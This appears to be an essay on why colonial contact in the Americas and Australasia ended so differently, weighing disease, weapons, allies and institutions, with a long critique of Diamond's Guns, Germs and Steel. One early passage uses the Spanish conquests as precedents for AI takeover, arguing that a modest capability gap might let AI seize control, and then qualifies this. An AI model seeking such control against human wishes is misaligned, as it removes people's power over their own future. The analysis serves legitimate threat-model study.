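# Disease, weapons, allies and institutions in the outcomes of colonial contact, and what they imply for arguments about AI

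## What happened at contact, and what has to be explained

Colonial contact is the first sustained meeting of two societies that had been separate, together with the decades that follow it. From the late fifteenth century to the nineteenth, Spain, Portugal, Britain and later the United States expanded into lands whose peoples had different weapons, diseases and forms of government. Some peoples lost almost everyone within two generations, others lost their rulers and most of their population and then grew again, and a few kept colonial armies out for centuries. Historians, demographers and economists still disagree about why the outcomes differed so much.

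Spanish America alone covers most of the range of outcomes. The Taíno lived on Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, estimates that they most probably numbered between 200,000 and 300,000 at contact. Spanish officials counted little more than 26,000 in 1514, and a few thousand remained after the smallpox epidemic of 1518–19. In 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo reported a belief that fewer than 500 were left.

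The Nahua of central Mexico, whose most powerful state was the Aztec empire, and the Quechua speakers of the Andes, many of them Inca subjects, also came under Spanish rule and died in vast numbers. Yet Mexico had 1,651,958 Nahuatl speakers in 2020, according to *Población indígena hablante de náhuatl en México*, and Quechua speakers number in the millions. The Mapuche of southern Chile drove the Spanish out of most of their territory in a war that began in 1598, and remained independent until the Chilean army occupied the territory between 1861 and 1883.

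### Dates and parties

| Date | Place | Newcomers | People already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1492 | Hispaniola | Christopher Columbus, sailing for the Spanish Crown | The Taíno and their neighbours, in five main chiefdoms |
| 1519 | Mexico | Hernán Cortés with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors | The Aztec empire, its subject cities, and enemies such as Tlaxcala |
| 1532 | Peru | Francisco Pizarro with 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, at the end of a civil war |
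| 1788 | Australia | A British fleet of convicts and marines, who founded Sydney | Aboriginal peoples, among them the Eora around Sydney |
| 1803 | Tasmania | A small British party from Sydney | Tasmanian Aboriginal people |
| 1840 | New Zealand | The British Crown, through the Treaty of Waitangi | Māori, whose chiefs signed the treaty |
| 1846 | California | United States forces, at war with Mexico | Many Native nations, some of which had lived with Spanish missions since 1769 |

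These dates mark different kinds of event. The treaty of 1840 came about seventy years after Māori first dealt with British sailors, and in 1846 California's Native nations came under yet another colonial ruler. Even the Spanish dates are approximate. Livi Bacci notes that a Spanish expedition reached Mexico in 1517, two years before Cortés, and that one of Pizarro's companions reached the coast of Ecuador in 1526.

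Smallpox may have reached the Andes before Pizarro's troops did. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, counts this among the well-documented cases. Livi Bacci calls the idea, including the claim that smallpox killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac, a daring hypothesis. If Newson is right, the Inca state was already damaged when Pizarro arrived.

People who argue about artificial intelligence are drawn to the Spanish conquests because the Spanish parties were so small. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, considers the two conquests in the Americas alongside the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean under Afonso de Albuquerque. He concludes that a small force can occasionally win control of large regions with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI takeover,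 in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, might then require a smaller capability gap than many people suppose. A capability gap is a difference between two parties in their power to get what they want, whether from tools, organisation, knowledge or intelligence. Kokotajlo grants that the cases prove nothing about AI. How far they are even suggestive depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to predict it. A forecaster who considers the Mapuche as well as Mexico and Peru will be less sure that modest advantages end in conquest.

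### Who ruled, how many died, and who survived as a people

Kokotajlo's argument is about who ended up in charge. Conquest, depopulation and the disappearance of a people are different outcomes, and one can happen without the others, but much writing on the conquests treats them as one. Conquest is the transfer of political control, with or without mass death. Depopulation is a large fall in a people's numbers from any cause, including deaths, lost births and flight. A people survives if communities with a shared identity carry on, under their own government or somebody else's.

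In Mexico, the first two followed different timelines. Cortés landed in the spring of 1519, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521, but the Indigenous population kept shrinking for about another hundred years. Newson dates the first signs of recovery to the 1620s and 1630s, when Spain was still firmly in control. Newson also judges that the conquest itself killed far fewer people than the epidemics did. Steel swords and cavalry could therefore explain much of how Spain came to rule Mexico, but very little of the population loss.

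Disease also depopulated regions that Europeans had not conquered. In 1650 colonial rule had barely reached the Amazon basin, southern Chile or most of North America, but Newson thinks that few native societies there had escaped Old World diseases. By contrast, the Portuguese captured ports in the Indian Ocean without the help of epidemic disease, as Kokotajlo points out.

Peru offers a sharper test because the Spanish conquered both its highlands and its coast and ruled them under the same laws. Newson cites estimates that the population of the central Andean highlands fell by about 70 per cent between contact and 1571 (a ratio of 3.4 to 1), while that of the neighbouring coast fell by more than 98 per cent (58 to 1). Scholars dispute the exact figures but not the contrast, and studies of Ecuador and central Mexico also found heavier losses in the lowlands. Whatever gave the Spanish victory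 over the Incas therefore cannot by itself explain why a highland village was so much more likely to survive than a coastal one.

All such ratios depend on a starting population that nobody recorded. Modern estimates of the Americas' population in 1492 range from 8.4 million to 112.5 million. Newson expects an estimate of about 54 million, which the geographer William Denevan compiled from regional studies, to have the widest support. About 5.6 million Indigenous people were alive in 1650, so Denevan's estimate implies that the population fell by about 90%.

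Livi Bacci shows that the choice of starting population also affects the argument about causes. A higher estimate implies a steeper collapse, which draws historians towards a single overwhelming cause such as an epidemic. It also makes the colonists' demands look smaller, since the food and labour that a few thousand Spaniards seized would have been a small part of what millions of people produced. Published estimates for Hispaniola range from 60,000 to 8 million, so two scholars could agree on every Spanish count from 1508 onwards and still disagree about what destroyed Taíno society.

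The fall in population is not a count of deaths, because births can fall too. Newson complains that explanations of the collapse concentrate on mortality and neglect births. Epidemics that killed adults left fewer women of child-bearing age, and widowed survivors lost fertile years before they remarried, if custom allowed it. A decline of only 1 per cent a year halves a population in seventy years, so a people can dwindle without any single catastrophe.

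Livi Bacci writes that survivors on Hispaniola often had children with Spaniards, enslaved Africans or Indigenous people whom the colonists had shipped in from elsewhere. Colonial officials no longer counted these families as Indian, which also accounts for some of the missing people.

This matters for the third outcome, because generations of historians concluded that the Taíno had died out when they had only disappeared from Spanish records. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Culture, Once Believed Extinct, Is Flourishing* covers a museum exhibition on Taíno heritage and treats the old belief as a mistake. American Indian Magazine's *Taíno Survival* reports that researchers are documenting the history of surviving Native communities in eastern Cuba. There is also evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* cites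 work that traced particular maternal lineages from Puerto Rico before contact to present-day islanders. Tasmanian Aboriginal people and California's Native nations have living descendants too.

The fate of the Taíno is better described as near-annihilation, meaning the loss of about nine-tenths or more of a people and the end of its independent society, though descendants survive. Central Mexico is a borderline case under this definition. Its population fell from somewhere between 10 and 25 million to about 1 million, also a loss of nine-tenths or more, and the Aztec state was gone. But a million people could still fill towns, which the Spanish governed largely through Indigenous lords and existing systems of tribute. The few thousand remaining Taíno, whom the colonists had divided among hundreds of masters, could not keep a society going in the same way. The proportion lost is therefore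 a weaker guide to a society's survival than the number of people left and what the colonisers did with them.

### Land, labour and intent

Colonisers wanted different things in different places. In Mexico and Peru they wanted mainly silver, tribute and workers. In the early decades they usually relied on the encomienda, a grant that gave a colonist the labour or tribute of a named group of Indigenous people. Australia, Tasmania and California after 1846 are cases of settler colonialism, in which newcomers come to stay and want the land more than the labour of the people living on it. A coloniser who lives off other people's work has some reason to keep them alive. Newson counts the need for a labour force among the restraints on Spanish destruction, but this restraint could fail completely, as it did when Taíno society collapsed under the encomienda.

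Whether any of these episodes was a genocide is a narrower matter than how many people died. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), genocide means any of five acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
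- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births;
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

Four of the five acts require no direct killing. All five require the intent, which the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* describes as the hardest element to determine. The perpetrators must have meant to destroy the group physically, and an intention to destroy its culture or disperse it is not enough. Courts have also tended to look for a plan or policy of a state or organisation, though the definition does not mention one.

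An epidemic that nobody meant to spread is therefore not genocide, even if it kills nine people in ten, while a campaign with far fewer victims can be if it targets a substantial part of the group. The Genocide Convention dates from 1948, after the events discussed here, but the UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect holds that earlier events may have fitted its definition. Historians apply the word to the colonial past in that sense, and the disputes over Tasmania and California are largely about evidence of what settlers and officials intended.

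### Four rival explanations

One explanation is that disease decided the outcome, because smallpox, measles and other infections caused virgin-soil epidemics (outbreaks in populations with no previous exposure, where nearly everyone can fall ill at once). A second is that weapons, ships and military organisation let Europeans choose where to strike and let a few hundred soldiers beat armies many times their size. Other historians credit local allies, arguing that Indigenous enemies of the Aztecs and Incas did most of the fighting and that the Europeans benefited from divisions they had not created. A fourth explanation emphasises colonial institutions and aims, especially whether the newcomers set up extractive institutions, which are rules that let a small group take wealth or labour from the majority and that only weakly protect property and rights.

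These explanations compete less directly than their supporters sometimes imply. Weapons and allies mainly help explain who ruled, and institutions mainly help explain who survived and recovered. Disease is the exception and the main source of dispute, because its advocates use it to explain both military defeat and mass death. Spaniards who saw the population collapse mentioned disease but did not think it was a sufficient explanation. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, reports that conquerors, missionaries and administrators also blamed serfdom and the confiscation of labour, overwork, economic and social dislocation, and war.

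The four also describe mostly proximate causes, meaning immediate ones, such as the steel swords that Pizarro's men carried. Ultimate causes explain why the proximate ones were present, such as why a Spanish expedition had steel and horses in 1532 and the Inca army had neither. The usual candidate is the early start of farming in Eurasia, which supported dense populations, specialised crafts and the infections that thrive in crowds. This may well explain why Europeans crossed the ocean with such advantages. It is less able to explain why the peoples they met fared differently. The Incas lost an empire to the Spaniards, while the Mapuche, who had no central state, held out for almost three centuries, and Eurasian farming was equally old in both cases.

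## Guns, Germs and Steel and its critics

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) is the best-known version of the argument from early farming. It won a Pulitzer Prize and sold over a million copies. Diamond came to history from physiology and evolutionary biology, and thought historians could learn from such fields how to compare cases systematically. His book opens with a conversation in New Guinea in 1972, in which a local politician named Yali asked him why white people had developed so much "cargo" (manufactured goods) when New Guineans had so little of their own.

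In *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, a talk that condenses *Guns, Germs and Steel*, Diamond (1997) compared whole continents, asking why the peoples of the Americas, Africa and Australia did not conquer Europe instead. In 1500 much of Eurasia had iron tools and organised states, while the Aztecs and Incas were only beginning to experiment with bronze and all Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering.

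### From Cajamarca back to the first farms

In *Guns, Germs and Steel*, Diamond uses Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532 to connect recent history to ancient history. He asks why Atahualpa did not lead an army to Europe instead. The proximate causes he gives are that the Spaniards had horses, steel swords and guns, and that Old World diseases had spread ahead of them. He also lists Spain's ocean-going ships, a government that could build and crew them, and written reports from which later explorers learned what earlier ones had found. Diamond then asks why Spain had each of these advantages and the Incas did not, and he traces the differences to the wild plants and animals that people had around them at the end of the last Ice Age.

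Very few large animals make good livestock. A suitable species must eat what people can supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, submit to a leader and not panic inside a fence. *The World According to Jared Diamond* (McNeill, 2001) repeats Diamond's count that people have domesticated only 14 of the world's 148 large herbivorous mammals, and that 13 of the 14 lived wild in Eurasia. Most of the big mammals of the Americas died out about 13,000 years ago, perhaps because the first people to arrive hunted them, which left only the llama and alpaca as large livestock. Eurasia also had more suitable wild plants, especially large-seeded cereals, though Diamond thinks this difference was less extreme.

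Useful species then had to spread. In what is known as the axis hypothesis, Diamond argues that crops and animals spread easily from east to west but with difficulty from north to south, because day length and climate are similar at the same latitude. Eurasia's long axis runs east–west, and the wheat, barley, sheep and goats of the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East soon reached other parts of the continent. In the Americas, where the long axis runs north–south, llamas never reached Mexico, Mexican turkeys never reached the Andes, and maize took thousands of years to adapt to North America's shorter growing season.

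Farming and herding support ten to a hundred times as many people on the same land as hunting and gathering. Food surpluses can feed rulers and craftspeople who grow no food, and societies with these surpluses developed metal weapons, writing and centralised states. Dense populations living beside livestock also acquired epidemic diseases, along with some resistance to them. Diamond regards the causal chain from farming and herding as most direct for horses and germs, and less direct for guns, ships and writing.

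Diamond also argues that more people in more societies will produce more inventions, and that a society that gives up a useful practice can relearn it from its neighbours. His extreme example is Tasmania, where rising seas cut off a few thousand people from the Australian mainland for about 10,000 years. Fishing and bone tools had disappeared there by about 1500 BC, and the Tasmanians had no neighbours to relearn them from.

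Diamond offered his geographic account as an alternative to racial explanations. He thought that many people, including eminent scientists, privately attributed Europe's dominance to superior intelligence, and would continue to until they had a convincing alternative. He found no evidence of such a difference between populations. If geography accounts for Eurasia's head start, no biological explanation is needed. Diamond makes the same point on a smaller scale by comparing the Māori with the Moriori, two peoples of common Polynesian ancestry. His critics' explanations do not rely on race either, so the case against racial explanations does not depend on the details of his geography.

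### Testing the axis hypothesis

The axis hypothesis is the easiest part of the book's argument to question by looking at a map. McNeill, a historian who accepts much of the book, points out that Shanghai, Lhasa, Delhi, Basra and Marrakesh all lie close to thirty degrees north but have very different climates. Cattle spread from south-west Asia to both Sweden and South Africa. They became fundamental in India but never mattered much in China because of social and economic obstacles. Australia is wider from east to west than from north to south, which should have been an advantage on this hypothesis. McNeill does find the argument persuasive for maize, which had to adapt genetically to new day lengths as it moved north.

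Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, split the hypothesis into two claims and tested each. The first is that cultural practices spread more easily between similar environments, and the second is that environments were more alike within Eurasia than within other continents.

To test the claim about similar environments, they paired each of 1,094 traditional societies from the world's mainlands with its 100 nearest neighbours, where the data allowed. They recorded whether the two societies in each pair had the same version of a cultural trait, such as the main source of food or the rules of property, and built a separate statistical model for each of 54 traits. Each model related the odds of a match to the difference in temperature and aridity between the two homelands, the changes in both along the easiest route between them, and the difficulty of travel. Two societies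 may also match because they share ancestors or because each copied its other neighbours. The models accounted for both possibilities, using a family tree of the world's languages to estimate shared ancestry.

Pairs of societies with greater differences in climate were generally less likely to match, as Diamond would expect, though the difficulty of travel between them mattered more than climate. The findings on livestock fitted his account well, but those on crops fitted less well, because differences in temperature did not make neighbouring societies less likely to share the same main crop.

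To test the claim about Eurasia, Chira and colleagues measured the same barriers around 16 regions where people had independently domesticated plants or animals. They did this for the 100 societies nearest each region, then for the 100 nearest that were at least 2,500 kilometres away. Contrary to the claim, barriers were not consistently lower around the Eurasian regions, whether the researchers used recent climate data or reconstructions for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. The Fertile Crescent, Diamond's main example, had higher barriers than some other centres of early farming because it is watered by rivers but surrounded by large deserts. Around the Chinese regions, aridity changed gradually but the terrain was difficult.

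This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the axis hypothesis. Chira and colleagues measured obstacles to the spread of farming, not how fast wheat or sheep got past them. They used the locations of recently recorded societies in place of those of early farmers. Their climate data cover temperature and rainfall but not day length, the mechanism McNeill found most convincing.

Earlier, less direct tests had favoured Diamond. Chira and colleagues cite findings that historical empires tended to extend east and west, and that culture probably diffuses more easily in those directions. The Brown Daily Herald's *Research bolsters migration theory* (2011) reports that the biologists Sohini Ramachandran and Noah Rosenberg also found good evidence for the hypothesis. The two sets of results are compatible, because moving east or west could be easier in general even if Eurasia's deserts and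 mountains cancelled the benefit there.

More recent studies address other steps in Diamond's argument. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) describes the empirical support for his thesis as limited. It also cites work by Kelly in which many results in this field disappear after a proper correction for spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble one another. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) concludes that stronger seasons helped farming to begin and that dense population contributed to its invention. In Diamond's account, farming leads to dense population, so the influence may run both ways. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* considers the step from food surpluses to states alongside the competing hypotheses that cereals gave rulers something easy to tax and that writing let them record what people owed.

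None of this changes the fact that Eurasia had more domesticable species. McNeill accepts this, and Chira and colleagues count it among the least controversial of Diamond's ideas. Having more of these species could have given Eurasia an early lead even if crops and livestock spread no faster there than elsewhere.

### Did geography leave room for culture?

In *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism*, the geographer James Blaut rejects almost all of Diamond's theory. He accuses Diamond of environmental determinism, the doctrine that the natural environment determines a society's course, and of Eurocentrism, which treats world history as a natural progress towards European dominance. As Econlib notes, Diamond knew that earlier writers had long used geographical determinism to justify claims of racial superiority.

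Much of Blaut's case is that farmers can adapt crops to new conditions, as Native Americans did when they grew maize from Peru to Canada. By Diamond's own dates, farming began in China in about 7500 BC and in New Guinea in about 7000 BC, not long after it began in the Fertile Crescent in 8500 BC. The gap may shrink with further digging, because archaeologists have done much more work in the Middle East, where the dry climate preserves remains better.

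Blaut also thinks that some peoples could have farmed but preferred not to. The Khoi of southern Africa knew how their Xhosa neighbours grew crops, but most Khoi land was too dry for farming, and they remained herders. Only a narrow strait dotted with islands separated the foragers of northern Australia from the gardens of New Guinea. Diamond attributes the absence of farming in both places to a lack of suitable species and to barriers that kept foreign crops out. Blaut's simpler explanation is that herding and foraging served these peoples well.

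Diamond told Tom Laichas, in *A Conversation with Jared Diamond*, that Blaut had misunderstood the book and made dozens of factual errors on a page. He said the environment limits what is possible but does not determine what happens. Sometimes the limits are severe, as in the Arctic, where nobody could farm, whatever their culture, and elsewhere they are "fuzzy". He denied neglecting culture, saying the whole book describes how cultures responded to different surroundings.

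This defence works for the Arctic, and fairly well for Australia, which had only one native plant suitable for domestication, the macadamia nut. It is weaker where the limits are fuzzy, because something besides geography must then determine the outcome. The crop results in *Geography is not destiny* suggest that Blaut was right to think farmers could often stretch those limits. Blaut and Diamond disagree less about the conquests themselves than the tone of their dispute implies. Blaut agrees that the lack of immunity to Old World diseases was an important factor.

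### Why Europe, and not some other part of Eurasia

The charge of Eurocentrism is strongest against the book's final chapter, where Diamond asks why Europe came to dominate and China did not. He argues that mountains and peninsulas kept Europe divided into competing states, so Columbus could try one ruler after another until he found a backer. China's more connected landscape favoured a single empire, and one imperial command in 1433 ended its great ocean voyages. Blaut replies that most of the important developments took place in northern and western Europe, much of which is an open plain. He adds that Chinese technology and living standards kept pace with Europe's until the later eighteenth century.

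McNeill objects more generally that a permanent condition cannot explain a temporary result. Europe had the same mountains from the seventh to the ninth century, when it was divided and weak. India was politically fragmented for most of its recorded history, and outsiders conquered it repeatedly. Egypt was powerful in some periods and weak in others, though it had the same river throughout.

McNeill therefore separates the question "Why Eurasia?" from the question "Why Europe?" and thinks that Diamond answered only the first. He also doubts that Eurasia's success was very puzzling. About 80 per cent of humanity has lived there for the past 3,000 years, so one would expect most of the powerful societies to be there anyway. Diamond disputed this vigorously when the two shared a panel at the American Historical Association in January 2000. He had good reason to, because the size of Eurasia's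 population itself needs explaining, and his account of early farming helps to explain it.

Diamond has more difficulty explaining Europe's rise. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, economists who trace prosperity to political and economic institutions, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that his theory correctly places the first farming in Eurasia but cannot account for today's huge differences in wealth within it. Colonial history presents the same difficulty. Tomlinson, a historian of European expansion in Asia, observes in a 1998 review of the book that the British conquest of India and the Dutch conquest of Java rested neither on clearly superior weapons nor on disease. Both sides had inherited Eurasian farming, so Eurasia's advantage over other continents cannot explain who won. Tomlinson also complains that Diamond mentions capitalism only once and covers the history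 of political thought and state formation in a couple of pages.

### Power and the decision to use it

Frederick Errington and Deborah Gewertz, anthropologists who spent years in Papua New Guinea, think Diamond misunderstood Yali. In *Diamond's Argument about the Haves and Have-Nots* (Savage Minds, 2005), they argue that Yali's question was about equality. In their account, he resented Europeans who denied that New Guineans were of equal worth, and an answer about lucky geography would not have satisfied him.

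Errington and Gewertz find much of Diamond's account of guns, germs and steel plausible, but they object that he confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Europeans could not have dominated New Guinea without certain advantages, but having them does not explain why Europeans chose domination or what form they gave it. Errington and Gewertz also suspect that prosperous readers enjoy the book because it implies that nobody was to blame.

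Diamond's defenders found this unfair. Crooked Timber's *Bourdieu among the Anthropologists* (2005) complains that his anthropologist critics never explained exactly what they objected to in his reasoning. One reader replying to Errington and Gewertz on Savage Minds argued that Diamond doesn't need a theory of every society's motives, because if many societies can conquer their neighbours, at least one eventually will. Another reader objected that people's reasons for liking a book are not evidence against it. Diamond compares his work to that of psychologists who study murderers to understand murder, not to excuse it.

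The argument about probability is a good explanation of why conquest happened, but it does not explain what the conquerors did afterwards. A state with the power to destroy a people can also tax them, trade with them, take their land or leave them alone, and the number of survivors may depend on which it does. The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes therefore weakens Diamond's account of contact considerably, but his argument about geography only slightly.

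### Peoples who did not vanish

In his 1997 talk Diamond describes the original inhabitants of Australia, the Americas and southern Africa as "decimated, subjugated, or exterminated", and says that European guns and germs destroyed Aboriginal Australian society. Many archaeologists and anthropologists dislike this picture of peoples who disappeared. Their dissatisfaction grew after his next major book, *Collapse* (2005), about societies that ruined themselves or avoided doing so. Some of these critics held a seminar at an archaeological research centre in Arizona, which George Johnson covered in a newspaper report that EconoSpeak (2008) reposted. In 2010 Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee published *Questioning Collapse*, a collection of essays by fifteen scholars on both of Diamond's books. The contributors argue that societies usually adapt and continue in new forms, and the volume includes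 portraits of living communities whose ancestors had supposedly vanished.

In his interview with Laichas, Diamond defends *Collapse* on the grounds that it puts choice at the centre, because some societies solve their problems and others do not. A defender of the earlier book, *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, can point to his remark that the peoples in question are no longer "masters of their own lands". This is a claim about political control, which can be true of a people with many living descendants. The book's ultimate causes do not require any people to have vanished. The criticism applies to how Diamond describes outcomes, and it matters because he tends not to distinguish between them. He says that empires with iron tools "conquered or exterminated tribes with stone tools", but a theory of contact has to explain when tribes were conquered and when they were exterminated.

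### Why the origin of the gap does not settle the outcome

Diamond never claimed to predict single events. In a comparison with births that McNeill reports, Diamond said he could safely predict that between 480 and 520 of the next 1,000 babies born at a Los Angeles hospital would be boys, but he could not have predicted the sex of his own two children. He did think the result of competition between Europeans and Native Americans in North America was predictable. That forecast covers a continent over several centuries, and it could be correct even if many forecasts about particular peoples failed.

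A cause present to the same degree in two cases cannot explain why they turned out differently. Eurasia's head start explains why Spaniards were in Peru, but not why the coast lost a much larger share of its people than the highlands.

Diamond's account also compresses the timing of the conquests. He says European germs killed most Native Americans before they could reach the battlefield, but in central Mexico many of the deaths came after the Aztec capital fell, too late to explain the Spanish victory.

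The theory supports a rough ranking in which hunter-gatherers should have fared worst and large agricultural empires best, because the capability gap should be widest where people had no farming, metal or state. Tasmania fits, since its people were hunter-gatherers and were nearly annihilated. But the Taíno were also nearly annihilated, and they were farmers living in organised chiefdoms. The Incas, who had the largest state in the Americas, should also have fared better than the stateless Mapuche, but the Mapuche held out far longer.

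## The case that disease decided the outcome

Diamond's claim that germs caused most of the deaths in the Americas goes back to two historians of the 1970s. Alfred Crosby named virgin-soil epidemics and published the standard account of them in 1976. William McNeill made a similar argument in *Plagues and Peoples*. David Jones, a physician and historian who criticized the theory at length in 2003, writes that both men thought depopulation was inevitable once peoples with long experience of Old World diseases met peoples with none.

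Supporters of the disease theory use it to explain the conquests as well as the deaths. They argue that if smallpox had not reached the Aztecs and Incas, both would have been formidable opponents, and European weapons would have mattered much less. This argument appealed to historians who disliked older stories in which clever Spaniards outwitted gullible natives.

### How a virgin-soil epidemic kills

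People who survive smallpox or measles are normally immune to it afterwards. In early modern Europe these viruses circulated constantly, so most people caught them as children, when many viral infections are milder and healthy parents could nurse the sick. Most adults were therefore immune and could keep working during an outbreak.

In a community that had never been exposed to the virus, people of every age could fall ill in the same few weeks. Few were well enough to carry water, cook, plant or harvest, and some patients died who might have lived with simple nursing. Origins' *Early American Contagions* quotes Nahua witnesses to a smallpox epidemic in sixteenth-century Mexico, who said that many people "just died of hunger" because nobody could look after anyone else. Among people infected for the first time, measles and smallpox also tend to kill more adults than children, so communities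 lost farmers, parents and leaders.

A small society could suffer repeated epidemics of the same disease. A virus such as measles needs a steady supply of people who have not had it, and Newson cites estimates that measles persists only in populations of at least 200,000 to 500,000. In a smaller group it soon runs out of people to infect and disappears. If it returns forty years later, everyone born since the last outbreak is vulnerable.

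Surviving one disease also gave no protection against the next. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, list at least eight major diseases that struck the Americas, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus. They calculate that if each disease killed 30 per cent of the people still alive, about 95 per cent of the original population would eventually die. By comparison, the Black Death, a single disease, killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Diseases could also make each other worse. Measles, for example, suppresses part of the immune system and leaves survivors more vulnerable to tuberculosis.

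Iceland offers some of the best evidence for this mechanism, because its people were Europeans. The island had too few inhabitants to keep smallpox in circulation, and the virus arrived in 1707 after a long absence. It killed 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a year (36 per cent) by Jones's figures, while Koch and colleagues give a range of 20 to 25 per cent. Smallpox could evidently kill a quarter or a third of a population that lacked childhood exposure, without any inherited weakness or invading army. It did not kill nine-tenths, so the theory depends heavily on repeated epidemics to explain losses that large.

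### Acquired immunity and inherited weakness

Many books say that Native Americans had "no immunity" to European diseases, a phrase that combines a well-supported claim with a doubtful one. The adaptive part of the immune system learns to recognise a particular virus through exposure to it. Each person has to acquire this protection, apart from some short-lived antibodies that babies get from their mothers. The innate part responds to general features of microbes, and natural selection can change it over many generations. Native Americans in 1492 had certainly not acquired immunity to smallpox. It is much less clear whether they also had inherited weaknesses.

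Crosby played down the role of inherited weakness in 1976, though he later wrote of an Old World "superman" with both inherited and acquired defences. Early field evidence was against inherited weakness. In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied a first outbreak of measles among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil. Many people died, but he found no sign of innate susceptibility. The immunologist Francis Black later showed that Amazonian peoples respond normally to measles and several vaccines.

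Black proposed a subtler genetic explanation. Indigenous Americans descend from a small founding population and have unusually little variety in the molecules that display fragments of a virus to the immune system. A measles virus that had adapted to one patient might therefore attack the next more easily. Jones considers this plausible but unproven for the historical epidemics. The evidence for inherited susceptibility is stronger for tuberculosis, because researchers found weak cellular responses to it among the Yanomami, though heavy parasite infections could also explain those weak responses.

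Jones doubted that smallpox and measles had been in Europe long enough for much resistance to evolve. Ancient DNA has since made some inherited difference in resistance more believable. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that immune defences in West Eurasia grew stronger over the past 10,000 years. But this does not establish that Europeans had inherited protection against the diseases that killed the most people in the Americas. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) points out that smallpox and measles kept killing Europeans at high rates until vaccines arrived.

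Researchers have also looked for signs of past epidemics in Indigenous genomes. In one population on the Pacific coast of Canada, certain variants of the immune gene *HLA-DQA1* were almost universal before contact and became much rarer afterwards. *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent* treats this as evidence that variants suited to local infections became a handicap when European infections arrived. Collen and colleagues consider that reading speculative, because a variant's frequency can also change sharply by chance when a population shrinks. *Genome-Wide Selection Scans in Mexican Indigenous Populations* identifies possible selection on several immune genes in northern Mexico. Two of them help the body respond to *Salmonella*, the type of bacterium that researchers have linked to a major epidemic in colonial Mexico. If later work confirms such signals, they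 will show that some people's genes helped them survive, not that whole peoples were frail to begin with.

### Estimating a population that nobody counted

The lowest and highest modern estimates of the Americas' population in 1492 come from the anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Henry Dobyns, respectively. In 1939 Kroeber added up figures for each people at the time Europeans first met them. Critics replied that epidemics had often arrived before the Europeans who did the counting. Dobyns tried to correct for this in 1966. He took the lowest population that each region later reached, about 4.5 million in all, and multiplied it by 20 or 25, a ratio he based on well-documented epidemics among people without immunity. This gave a total of 90 to 112.5 million. Because his method assumes a catastrophic death rate, the total cannot serve as independent evidence that disease was catastrophic.

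Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook used tribute records to estimate that central Mexico alone had about 25 million people. They converted goods into money, money into households and households into people, then added the people exempt from tribute. Small errors in these steps multiply. When the statistician Rudolph Zambardino redid the calculation with its uncertainties included, he got a range of 2.2 to 28 million. The historian David Henige objected to the whole approach, including Cook and Borah's estimate of 8 million for Hispaniola, which relied on a disputed tribute count and an assumed rate of population decline before that count.

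Archaeologists avoid some of these problems by counting houses, settlements and fields, but they must guess how many were in use at once. They sometimes also apply the population density of a well-studied area to similar land elsewhere. Local studies help to check such guesses. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* (Hirst, Singarayer and colleagues, 2025) gives the first range of supported estimates for a society that built hundreds of mounds in the Bolivian Amazon. But that society flourished between about 400 and 1400, so the estimates indicate how many people the land could support, not how many lived there in 1492.

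Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates of the population of seven regions of the Americas before European contact and combined them in every possible way. The median total was 60.5 million, and half of the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They also compared older totals with the same figure of 6 million survivors in 1600.

| Estimate | People in 1492 | Method | Fall by 1600 if 6 million remained |
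|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber, 1939 | 8.4 million | Figures for each people at first contact | 29% |
| Denevan, 1992 | 53.9 million | Regional studies added together | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues, 2019 | 60.5 million | All published regional estimates combined | 90% |
| Dobyns, 1966 | 90–112.5 million | Lowest later population multiplied by 20 or 25 | 93–95% |

The three higher estimates differ by tens of millions of people but imply similar proportional losses. Only a total close to Kroeber's would imply a very different proportion, and Newson reports that most researchers now consider such low figures untenable. Koch and colleagues' range is less secure than it looks, because they gave every estimate equal weight, whatever its quality, and many of the estimates draw on the same few documents. The range therefore measures how much scholars disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same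 direction.

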